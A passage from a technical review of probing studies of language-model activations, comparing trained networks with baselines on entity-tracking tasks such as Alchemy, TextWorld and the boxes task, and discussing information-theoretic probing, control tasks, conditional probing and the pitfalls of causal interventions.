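| Untrained | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| No change | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
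| Most frequent state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

For single beakers, T5 scores 10.6 points higher than the untrained network and makes 30% fewer errors. The untrained network is only 2.2 points better than assuming that nothing changed. T5's advantage looks much larger for whole states, where its 14.3% is about 36 times the untrained network's 0.4%, but both measures are based on the same predictions.

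The whole-state ratio is larger for two reasons. First, all seven beakers must be right at once, which magnifies any difference between the networks. If errors were independent, entity scores of 75.5% and 64.9% would give whole-state scores of 14.0% and 4.8%. Second, the no-change baseline drops to zero because every instruction changes at least one beaker. The untrained network scores 0.4%, which suggests that its probe also mostly repeats the starting contents. The whole-state score thus shows that the trained network's activations reflect some changes, though the entity score shows that this affects few beakers.

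In TextWorld, the strongest baseline for entities is guessing the most frequent answer, which scores 81.8%, compared with 74.5% for the untrained network. T5 makes 83% fewer errors than this guess. For whole states, the untrained network is the stronger baseline, at 11.3% compared with 1.8% for the most frequent answer. Using the same baseline for both measures would therefore set it too low for one of them.

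In TextWorld, a probe on an untrained network does worse than a constant guess, probably because each proposition's usual answer is harder to learn. A single probe handles all propositions and can distinguish them only by vectors from the random encoder. The Othello probes could easily learn each square's usual state because they had separate weights for each square.

In TextWorld, BART's probe had its clearest lead on properties such as open, locked or eaten. It got all of a text's properties right 94.5% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the untrained network and less for either guess. For relations, such as which object is in which container, it scored 49.6%, compared with 30.1% for assuming no change. It most often got wrong which room lies north or east of another, although the layout is the same in every game.

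The text often names a new property, as in "You close the chest". Li, Nye and Andreas argue that this word overlap cannot explain the scores, since only about half of the actions share words with any proposition about the state. They did not train a probe on the words alone, which would have measured how much the overlap contributes to the scores.

To test which tokens carry the information, probes were also given the tokens of the wrong entity. In Alchemy, a probe that read the wrong beaker's description scored barely above the 32.4% achieved by guessing from frequency. In TextWorld, reading the chest's state from another object's tokens lowered the score by only 1.4 points for T5 and 2.4 for BART. The Alchemy result may simply reflect that each description contains its own beaker's starting contents. The TextWorld result suggests that much of the information the probe uses is not specific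 to the entity.

### What pretraining and fine-tuning contribute

A network fine-tuned without pretraining does not beat the best baseline's entity score on either dataset. It scores 62.8% in Alchemy, the same as assuming no change, and 81.2% in TextWorld, just below the frequency guess. T5 with pretraining but no fine-tuning scores 74.1% and 94.3%, close to its scores with both. Li, Nye and Andreas conclude that the readable state comes mainly from pretraining.

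That holds for T5's entity scores but less well elsewhere in the table. For BART in Alchemy, pretraining accounts for 4.4 of the 10.1 points gained over the untrained network. For whole states, T5 scores 4.3% with pretraining alone and 14.3% with both pretraining and fine-tuning, while networks with fine-tuning alone score 1.5%. Fine-tuning adds a good deal once a network has learned English. The Alchemy training set has only 3,657 sequences of instructions, which is very little text to learn English from.

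The comparison also doesn't show whether pretraining supplies a way of updating the contents of a beaker or just good vectors for words such as "drain" and "red". As with place names, testing a randomised-block network would help to distinguish the two.

### Unchanged, emptied or mixed

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, sorted the Alchemy results by what had happened to each beaker. In 62.7% of cases, its contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, the beaker had been emptied, which is often clear from one instruction, such as to drain the fourth beaker, without knowing what was in it. Only the remaining 12.4% required combining the starting contents with later changes. The probe was right on 86.8% of the first two groups combined and on 3.1% of the last.

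The error rates that Li, Nye and Andreas give for BART fit this account. Their probe was wrong on 13.3% of unchanged beakers and 44.6% of changed ones. Combined with Kim and Schuster's shares, that implies roughly the following accuracies:

| What happened to the beaker | Share of cases | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Contents the same as at the start | 62.7% | 87% |
| Emptied | 24.9% | about 81% |
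| Some other change | 12.4% | 3% |

When the BART probe was wrong, it always gave either the starting contents (36.8% of errors) or "empty" (63.2%). It was in effect choosing between these two answers. A predictor that always chose correctly between them would score 87.6%, about 12 points more than the probe, without working out the result of mixing two liquids.

Choosing between the two is not always trivial. In one of Kim and Schuster's examples, the instruction is to pour out "the last red beaker", and finding that beaker requires knowing what the beakers contain. The probe's success on emptied beakers is therefore evidence that BART's encoder links an instruction to the beaker it affects. There is almost no evidence that a linear probe can read a beaker's new contents when it isn't empty.

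Li, Nye and Andreas also trained a stronger probe, a BART decoder that writes out the final state from the encoder's activations. It got 53.5% of whole states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe and 0% for the same kind of decoder on an untrained encoder. The activations may encode the state nonlinearly, or the decoder, which is itself a large network, could have learned to carry out the instructions from whatever text the activations preserve. The 0% result does not rule out the second explanation, because the untrained encoder scrambles that text. Training the same decoder on the token embeddings would be a better test.

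Kim and Schuster also found that many propositions in TextWorld were true in every game, such as the chest drawer being in the bedroom. For the rest, guessing the most common answer in the training data was right 88.5% of the time. This makes the probe's 96.9% less striking, but the two figures cover different sets of propositions, so their difference does not measure how much the probe improves on guessing.

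The no-change baseline is weaker when more of the state changes. *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (2023) probes networks that predict an agent's actions and compares them with both this baseline and an untrained network. According to the paper, the no-change baseline should do badly on the agent's own location, because the agent keeps moving.

The same split matters when a model gives the answers itself. In *RLVR-World* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning to predict the next state of text games was right in 73.6% of cases where the state stayed the same and 33.1% where it changed. Its overall accuracy was 57.0%.

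### Copying an emptied beaker into another text

To test whether the networks use the information, Li, Nye and Andreas transplanted activations between two texts with the same starting contents. The first text ended with an instruction that emptied the first beaker, and the second with one that emptied the second beaker. In the encoder's activations for the first text, they replaced those at the second beaker's opening description with the corresponding activations from the second text. No real text produced this combination, but if the activations describe the current state, the network should treat both beakers as empty.

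The decoder then wrote the next instruction. With the mixed activations, 75.4% of T5's instructions and 57.7% of BART's were possible with both beakers empty. With the unmixed activations, the figures were 29.1% and 37.9% for T5, and 16.1% and 20.4% for BART.

The change is large, which shows that the decoder uses information stored at the opening description. Kim and Schuster object that every transplanted beaker had been drained by an instruction. The experiment therefore shows that the word "drain" leaves a trace on that beaker's description and that the trace affects the output, but not that the activations contain the beaker's full contents. Kim and Schuster suggest repeating the experiment with instructions that do not reveal the final state. The Othello edits already met a similar requirement, since the network had to produce the legal moves for a specific new board.

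### Seven boxes

Kim and Schuster designed a new task to exclude these shortcuts. A text describes the contents of seven boxes, followed by up to 12 operations that put objects in, remove them or move them between boxes. None of the operations is a general instruction to empty a box regardless of its contents, and nothing about an object suggests which box it should be in. They tested the models without a probe, by asking them to complete a sentence about one box.

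Flan-T5 and the original GPT-3 mostly repeated the starting contents, so they did well on boxes whose contents were the same as at the start and failed on nearly all the others. GPT-3.5, which had also been trained on code, was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on a box. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) keeps the breakdown by number of operations, because a model can get a box right by copying its starting contents when no operation affects it.

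Another test, on the boxes task, resembles the comparison of pretraining and fine-tuning in Alchemy. After fine-tuning on the task, a pretrained T5 was almost perfect on new texts in the same format, but a T5 given the same training from random weights almost always predicted that the box was empty.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) criticises the task, arguing that moving objects between numbered boxes is unlike following a story. Using more natural narratives, it finds that models with under a billion weights can track entities without special training on code. These tests also measure behaviour, so they don't show what a probe could read from the models.

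### Probing larger models for the contents of boxes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, probed CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B on a version of the boxes task. They read the activations at the last word before the answer, as in "Box 1 contains the", and trained three kinds of linear probe for each of the 100 possible objects. The global probe predicted which box held the object, or that none did. The local probe predicted whether the object was in the box named in the question. The mention probe predicted whether the text had mentioned the object.

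Tang and colleagues scored the global and local probes only on mentioned objects, so that the probes would not get easy credit for the many absent ones. In CodeLlama, the global probes stayed below 30%, compared with 12% for guessing among eight answers. The local probes reached almost 90%, and the mention probes also did well. Results for Llama were similar. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models collect the information relevant to one box when the question arrives, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes.

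The 50% chance level used for the local score is too low. If the mentioned objects were spread evenly over the seven boxes, always answering "not in this box" would be right about 86% of the time. The even spread is a rough assumption, but a baseline this high makes an accuracy near 90% weak evidence on its own.

F1 is less informative than the two measures it combines: precision (the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of the objects in the box that the probe finds).

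| Model and token read | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, last word before the answer | 89% | 63% | 57% |
| CodeLlama, box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| CodeLlama, box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Llama, box number in an operation | 85% | 51% | 15% |

The first and third rows have almost the same accuracy, but the probes in the third miss most of the objects, and most of their positive predictions are wrong. The 57% precision at the last word is much better evidence that the model has computed what is in the box, since the box holds at most three of the 100 objects. Tang and colleagues did not probe an untrained network or the token embeddings. The mention probes partly serve as an input baseline, because even untrained attention would pass on which objects the text has mentioned.

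Tang and colleagues then found that the models can answer correctly without recording which box an object left. The models attach a "removed" signal to the object, regardless of which box it is in. This works in the original task because each object exists only once. But if a text puts the hat in Box 3 and then says to remove it from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama treated it as gone from Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and Llama in 49%. Erasing the signal at the word "hat" corrected 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's. A correct answer in the original task therefore doesn't prove that the model tracks each box.

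### A network that solves the task without a readable state

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on programs of 16 assignments, such as a = 1 followed by b = a, each ending with a question about one variable. The network answered over 99.9% of new questions correctly. Yet when they probed the end of each line for the values of all variables so far, the probe on the best layer recovered only 30.9% of the assigned values and 8.9% of complete states.

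Even these low scores may reflect little tracking. After the first line, the probe has only one value to report, and that value appears in the text just before the token it reads. If all 16 lines count equally, a probe that gets only the first line right would score 6.3% on complete states. On single values, guessing at random among ten digits would score 10%, and guessing the program's most common value would score higher because many variables copy the same number.

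The network still follows the assignments. When Wu and colleagues replaced activations along the chain leading to the answer with those from a program with a different starting number, they could make the network output that number. The network passes on the values it needs without storing them all in one place. Storing the whole state is more useful to the Othello network, because the legal moves depend on the whole board, while the question about a program concerns one variable. So a low score from a probe for the complete state does not show that a network cannot track it.

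### Is the answer already in the prompt?

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses a baseline suited to texts of this kind, which is guessing among the values that appear in the prompt. In the paper's main task, a text assigns one of 25 possible words to each of six names, and a probe has to recover the word for one name. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the probe is 9.6 times as accurate as guessing among all 25 words, but only 2.3 times as accurate as guessing among the six in the prompt.

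Whether a probe appears to beat guessing on Python programs from standard coding tests depends on the baseline. Ravulapalli and Chadha used a probe to recover a variable's final value from the activations of four code models. It scored about three times the 10% expected from guessing among ten possible values. But the prompt typically contained about three candidate values, and the probe scored 0.9 to 1.2 times the 31% expected from guessing among those. They could not distinguish its score from that second baseline for any of the four models.

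They also applied a version of the no-change control to the boxes task. Their probes recovered a box's original description with a score of 0.54 to 0.87, depending on the model, but its current contents with a score of only 0.00 to 0.29. On a test where the model has to predict a program's output, probes also read stated information much better than information that had to be worked out, with the given input at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance and the computed output at 2.7 to 5.1 times chance.

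The outcome was different in an experiment where six models followed a variable through Python programs that did not contain the answer. A probe could often recover the right value even when the model's answer was wrong. It scored 5.8 to 9.3 times the baseline of guessing among the candidates. This is better evidence of a computed state, though the probe never did better than the model's own scores for the possible answers.

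Their closest substitute for an untrained control was to probe copies of Pythia saved during training. In the task with six names, accuracy rose from 26% at the earliest public copy of Pythia-1.4B to 97% at the last. Guessing among the words in the prompt would give 17%, and accuracy in Pythia-410M never rose above that. Training clearly makes the pairing of names and words easier to read in the larger model. But the pairings never change within a text, so a network can get them right by looking up the original statement.

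## What a margin over a baseline measures

A lead of 10 points over a baseline of 89% removes almost all the remaining errors, while the same lead over a baseline of 50% removes a fifth of them. To compare cases with such different baselines, we can divide each margin by the room the baseline leaves for improvement:

share of error removed = (trained − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The result is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse. Liétard and colleagues used the same formula for cities.

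| Case | Score | Trained | Baseline | Type of baseline | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess squares, linear probe | Accuracy | 99.6% | 74.7% | Untrained network | 98% |
| Othello squares, MLP probe | Accuracy | 98.3% | 73.8% | Untrained network | 94% |
| TextWorld entities | Accuracy | 96.9% | 81.8% | Most frequent state | 83% |
| Places, latitude | R² | 0.89 | 0.79 | Static entity vectors | 48% |
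| Alchemy entities | Accuracy | 75.5% | 64.9% | Untrained network | 30% |

The margins for places and Alchemy are almost the same size, but the places margin removes nearly half of the error left by the baseline, while the Alchemy margin removes less than a third.

The row for places is not strictly comparable with the others. Accuracy counts every wrong answer once, while R² depends on squared errors. Compared with the entity vectors, Llama-2's probe reduces squared error by 48%, root-mean-square error by 28% and median error by 69%. The formula also treats a score of 1 as attainable, which is true for a board that the moves fully determine, but probably not for coordinates, because several places can have the same name.

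The share depends on the baseline as much as on the network. For places, it rises from 48% to 79% when GloVe's averaged word vectors replace the entity vectors, and it is negative when the baseline is a predictor that knows each place's true country. In Othello, the MLP scores of Brodjian and colleagues give a share of 94% over the untrained network, as in the table, but 87% over the raw list of moves.

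The share also depends on the unit of scoring. When T5's probe has to get a whole text right instead of a single entity, the share drops from 83% to 48% in TextWorld and from 30% to 14% in Alchemy, while the ratio of the trained score to the baseline rises.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a network cannot add information about a property to its input, so no margin can measure how much it added. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

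I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left for an ideal predictor that sees R. By a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, no computation on a sentence can increase its information about T. If no two sentences produce the same activations, an ideal predictor could also recover the sentence from the activations, so the computation loses nothing either. The two quantities are therefore equal:

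I(T; sentence) = I(T; activations)

The argument also applies to a random network, so the raw list of Othello moves, the untrained network and the trained network all contain the complete board. In this sense, even a unique place name contains the place's coordinates, because the ideal predictor can include an atlas.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer. They advise researchers to use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. With perfect probes, comparing BERT with word vectors would measure only how much a word's context matters in the language, not any property of BERT. They accept that a network may make information easier to extract, but leave others to define ease of extraction.

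Their own results show why a definition is needed. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText word vectors in eleven languages, and for each estimate they trained 50 MLP probes and kept the best. BERT's activations determine the word, so they must carry at least as much part-of-speech information as the word's fastText vector. Yet the estimate for BERT was slightly lower in six of the languages, by up to 0.13 bits. Even well-tuned probes therefore fall short of the ideal predictor, and their scores depend on how easy the information is to read.

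Pimentel and colleagues also report that BERT adds at most 12% to what fastText provides about the grammatical relation between two words. The 12% is a share of the total uncertainty about that relation, which is 4.48 bits in English. FastText leaves 1.00 bit unexplained and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes 55% of the uncertainty that fastText leaves.

### Usable information and conditional probing

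Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* that estimating mutual information was never the goal. An encrypted document and its plain text have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. A network may do something similar to decryption, and a probe with limited powers can measure the benefit.

They build on a theory of usable information by Xu and colleagues. The researcher first chooses a family V of allowed probes, such as all linear ones, and then defines the remaining uncertainty by the best probe in that family:

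H_V(T | R) = the lowest average of −log p(T | R) that any probe in V can reach

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V is a smaller family, computation can increase usable information. For example, an Othello network that turns a list of moves into a linear code for the board creates information that linear probes can use, even though the moves already determine the board. A margin over a baseline estimates the difference in usable information between the network and the baseline. It measures how much easier the information is for one kind of probe to read, so a margin found with linear probes may not hold for MLP probes.

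A plain margin has a further weakness, which is that it penalises a network for discarding what the baseline already contains. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe both. If B is the baseline's features and φ(x) the activations, the plain margin is

Perf(φ(x)) − Perf(B)

and the conditional one is

Perf([B; φ(x)]) − Perf([B; 0])

where the brackets join two vectors and the zeros only fill the space of the missing activations.

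The plain and conditional margins can differ widely. Suppose an Othello network's activations hold +1 for each of the player's own discs, −1 for each of the opponent's, and a random +1 or −1 for each empty square. Suppose also that B records only which squares are filled, that 53% of them are, and that each player owns half the discs. A probe on the activations can't tell empty squares from filled ones, so it gets 53% of squares right. A probe on B gets 73.5% right, because it identifies every empty square and guesses the colour of each disc. The plain margin is therefore −20.5 points, even though the activations contain the colour of every disc. A probe on the activations and B together gets every square right, so the conditional margin is +26.5 points.

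Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this in language models. Part-of-speech information in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, declined in the later layers when measured by the plain margin over the token embeddings. The conditional margin showed that the part of this information missing from the embeddings lasted into much deeper layers, and that the decline came mainly from the network discarding what the embeddings already supplied. Conditioning made no difference for sentiment or for the names of people and organisations.

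For places, the two margins are nearly equal. Barenholtz appended static word vectors to Llama-2's activations, and R² rose by at most 0.01. The activations already contain almost everything a linear probe could use from the static vectors, so Llama-2's lead of 0.35 to 0.41 over GloVe is close to what its activations add to those vectors.

Conditional probing still needs an untrained network for comparison. Random features of the moves would also add information to a record of the filled squares, so a positive conditional margin does not prove that the network learned anything. Researchers could use the untrained network's activations as the baseline B, which would show what training adds to them.

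### Control tasks

Another way to find out what a probe contributes is to give it a task unrelated to the world. In their control tasks, Hewitt and Liang assign each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence. The probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

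On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model built from LSTMs, a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most common way to regularize such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

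A control task measures how easily a probe can memorise, and an untrained network measures how much of the answer survives without learned layers. Hewitt and Liang's results include a case where the two disagree. They fed ELMo's trained word vectors through an untrained LSTM and compared it with ELMo's second layer:

| Linear probe reads | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
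| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The untrained LSTM's high accuracy on the real task shows that a probe needs almost nothing from ELMo's trained layers. Its selectivity, a respectable 20.6 points, would not show this on its own. The control task shows that words are harder to identify from ELMo's second layer, so the probe must get its 96.6% accuracy there partly from something other than word identity. Accuracy alone would suggest that this layer had learned nothing about grammar.

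Pimentel and colleagues doubt that researchers should penalise memorisation at all, since learning a language involves a good deal of it. They also point out that the ideal model for a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random labels. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's table supports that doubt, because the same linear probe learned the random labels 10 points better on one network than on the other.

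A control that gives each word a random label does not transfer directly to board games, because nearly every position is new. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to steps in a model's written reasoning. A probe's main shortcut there is the position of a step, so one control shuffles the real labels among steps at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels than on the control. An equivalent control for Othello would swap boards between games at the same move number. A probe trained on the swapped boards could at best learn the most common colour for each square at each move number. Nanda and colleagues measured the accuracy of that prediction directly, at 61.8%.

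### How the design of a probe changes the margin

The margin can change severalfold even when the networks and the property stay the same. Each pair of rows below varies one aspect of the design, though the image models in the third pair also differ in other ways.

| Comparison | Trained | Baseline | Margin | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech in ELMo, linear probe | 97.2% | 96.3% | 0.9 | 24% |
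| Part of speech in ELMo, MLP probe | 97.3% | 97.1% | 0.2 | 7% |
| Othello, black or white, linear probe | 79.6% | 73.3% | 6.3 | 24% |
| Othello, black or white, MLP probe | 98.3% | 73.8% | 24.5 | 94% |
| Figures in drawn scenes, 384 activations | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 75% |
| Figures in drawn scenes, 1,024 activations | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 65% |
| Part of speech, all of the probe's training data | 97.0% | 93.7% | 3.3 | 52% |
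| Part of speech, 1% of the training data | 94.8% | 74.5% | 20.3 | 80% |

A larger probe shrinks the margin when it can compute what the trained layers computed, as with parts of speech. In Othello, a larger probe widens the margin, because only an MLP probe can compute a disc's color from whether it belongs to the current player and whose turn it is.

Adding activations helps the untrained network more than the trained one, as in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues. In their drawn scenes, the margin fell by more than half from the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, but the share of error removed fell only from 75% to 65%. Most of the apparent convergence in these scenes comes from both networks approaching the maximum score.

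More training data also helps the baseline, because the baseline leaves more for the probe to learn. Voita and Titov measured this in 2020 by counting the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe. A representation scores badly by their method if its probe needs many examples or a complicated rule. The penalty on large weights can also change the margin, as it did for the drawn scenes.

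The choice of layer usually favours the trained network, because it has many layers to choose from while static vectors offer only one set of features, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Barenholtz notes that the published pain scores for 25 language models come from the best of many layers. For places, he avoided this by choosing Llama-2's layer on a fifth of the training items, then scoring it once on the test items. An untrained network should get the same choice of layers as the trained one. In Othello, the linear margin is 7.2 points if both networks are read at layer 3, where the trained one does best, and 6.3 if the untrained one is read at its own best layer.

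### Whether interventions settle the matter

If a margin measures only how easy the information is to read, an alternative to the comparison is to edit the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. The best examples of such interventions come from Othello and chess. However, some intervention methods include a trained component, which can learn the task just as a probe can.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied one such family, called causal abstraction. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable and tests whether the network has a counterpart to it. In one of their tasks, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the network has to name the recipient. The variable is the order in which the names recur. The test has four steps:

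1. Run the network on two sentences and take the activations at one layer.
2. Convert both sets of activations into new coordinates with an invertible map.
3. Replace a fixed group of coordinates from one sentence with those from the other.
4. Convert the result back, let the network continue, and check whether it gives the name that the algorithm would give with the variable swapped.

Gradient descent learns the map by adjusting it until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm fits every network that solves the task. The activations determine the input, so the map can compute the right answer from them. Every possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it, so the map can select one that produces this answer.

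Beyond the theorem, they also ran experiments on networks that could not do the task. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, the test succeeded almost perfectly on Pythia-410M at every stage of training, including its random starting weights, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The test also worked on small Pythia models that never learned the task. In a simpler task, comparing pairs of vectors, the most complex map exceeded 80% on a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends testing causal methods on randomised copies too. Here, that would include fitting a new map to each copy.

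Linear maps were much better evidence. On Pythia-410M, their success roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training and came close to perfect only at the end. A linear map can rotate and stretch the activations, but it has little capacity to compute an answer that the network has not computed. Even so, it sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that it had learned some of the task. Testing on new items also helps. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data.

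The Othello and chess edits also could not have supplied the rules of the game, because the researchers never fitted the probes to the network's outputs. They did choose layers and edit strengths that worked, but those few settings cannot encode the rules. An untrained Othello network makes illegal moves 93% of the time, so editing one disc could not make it follow the rules on the altered board.

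A linear map fitted to outputs is less safe. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how it can join two unrelated directions. Imagine a language model in which coordinate a is −1 for a male subject and +1 for a female one but affects nothing, while coordinate b makes the next verb singular at −0.5 and plural at +0.5. A map can define a new coordinate along the diagonal between a and b. If we copy that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, both singular, then b changes to

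b + (1 − (−1))/2 = −0.5 + 1 = +0.5

and the verb becomes plural. The edit makes it look as if the model derives the number of the verb from the subject's gender, which it never does. *Parasite Features* reports finding such combinations with linear maps in real models, for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition. A probe fitted only to the subject's gender would have no reason to include b, unless gender and number were correlated in its training sentences.

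An edit that doesn't change the output can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a system that makes two internal copies of its input, A and B, and outputs "A or B". When the input is 1, switching off either copy alone changes nothing because the other is enough, so a researcher who tested only one at a time would conclude that the system uses neither.
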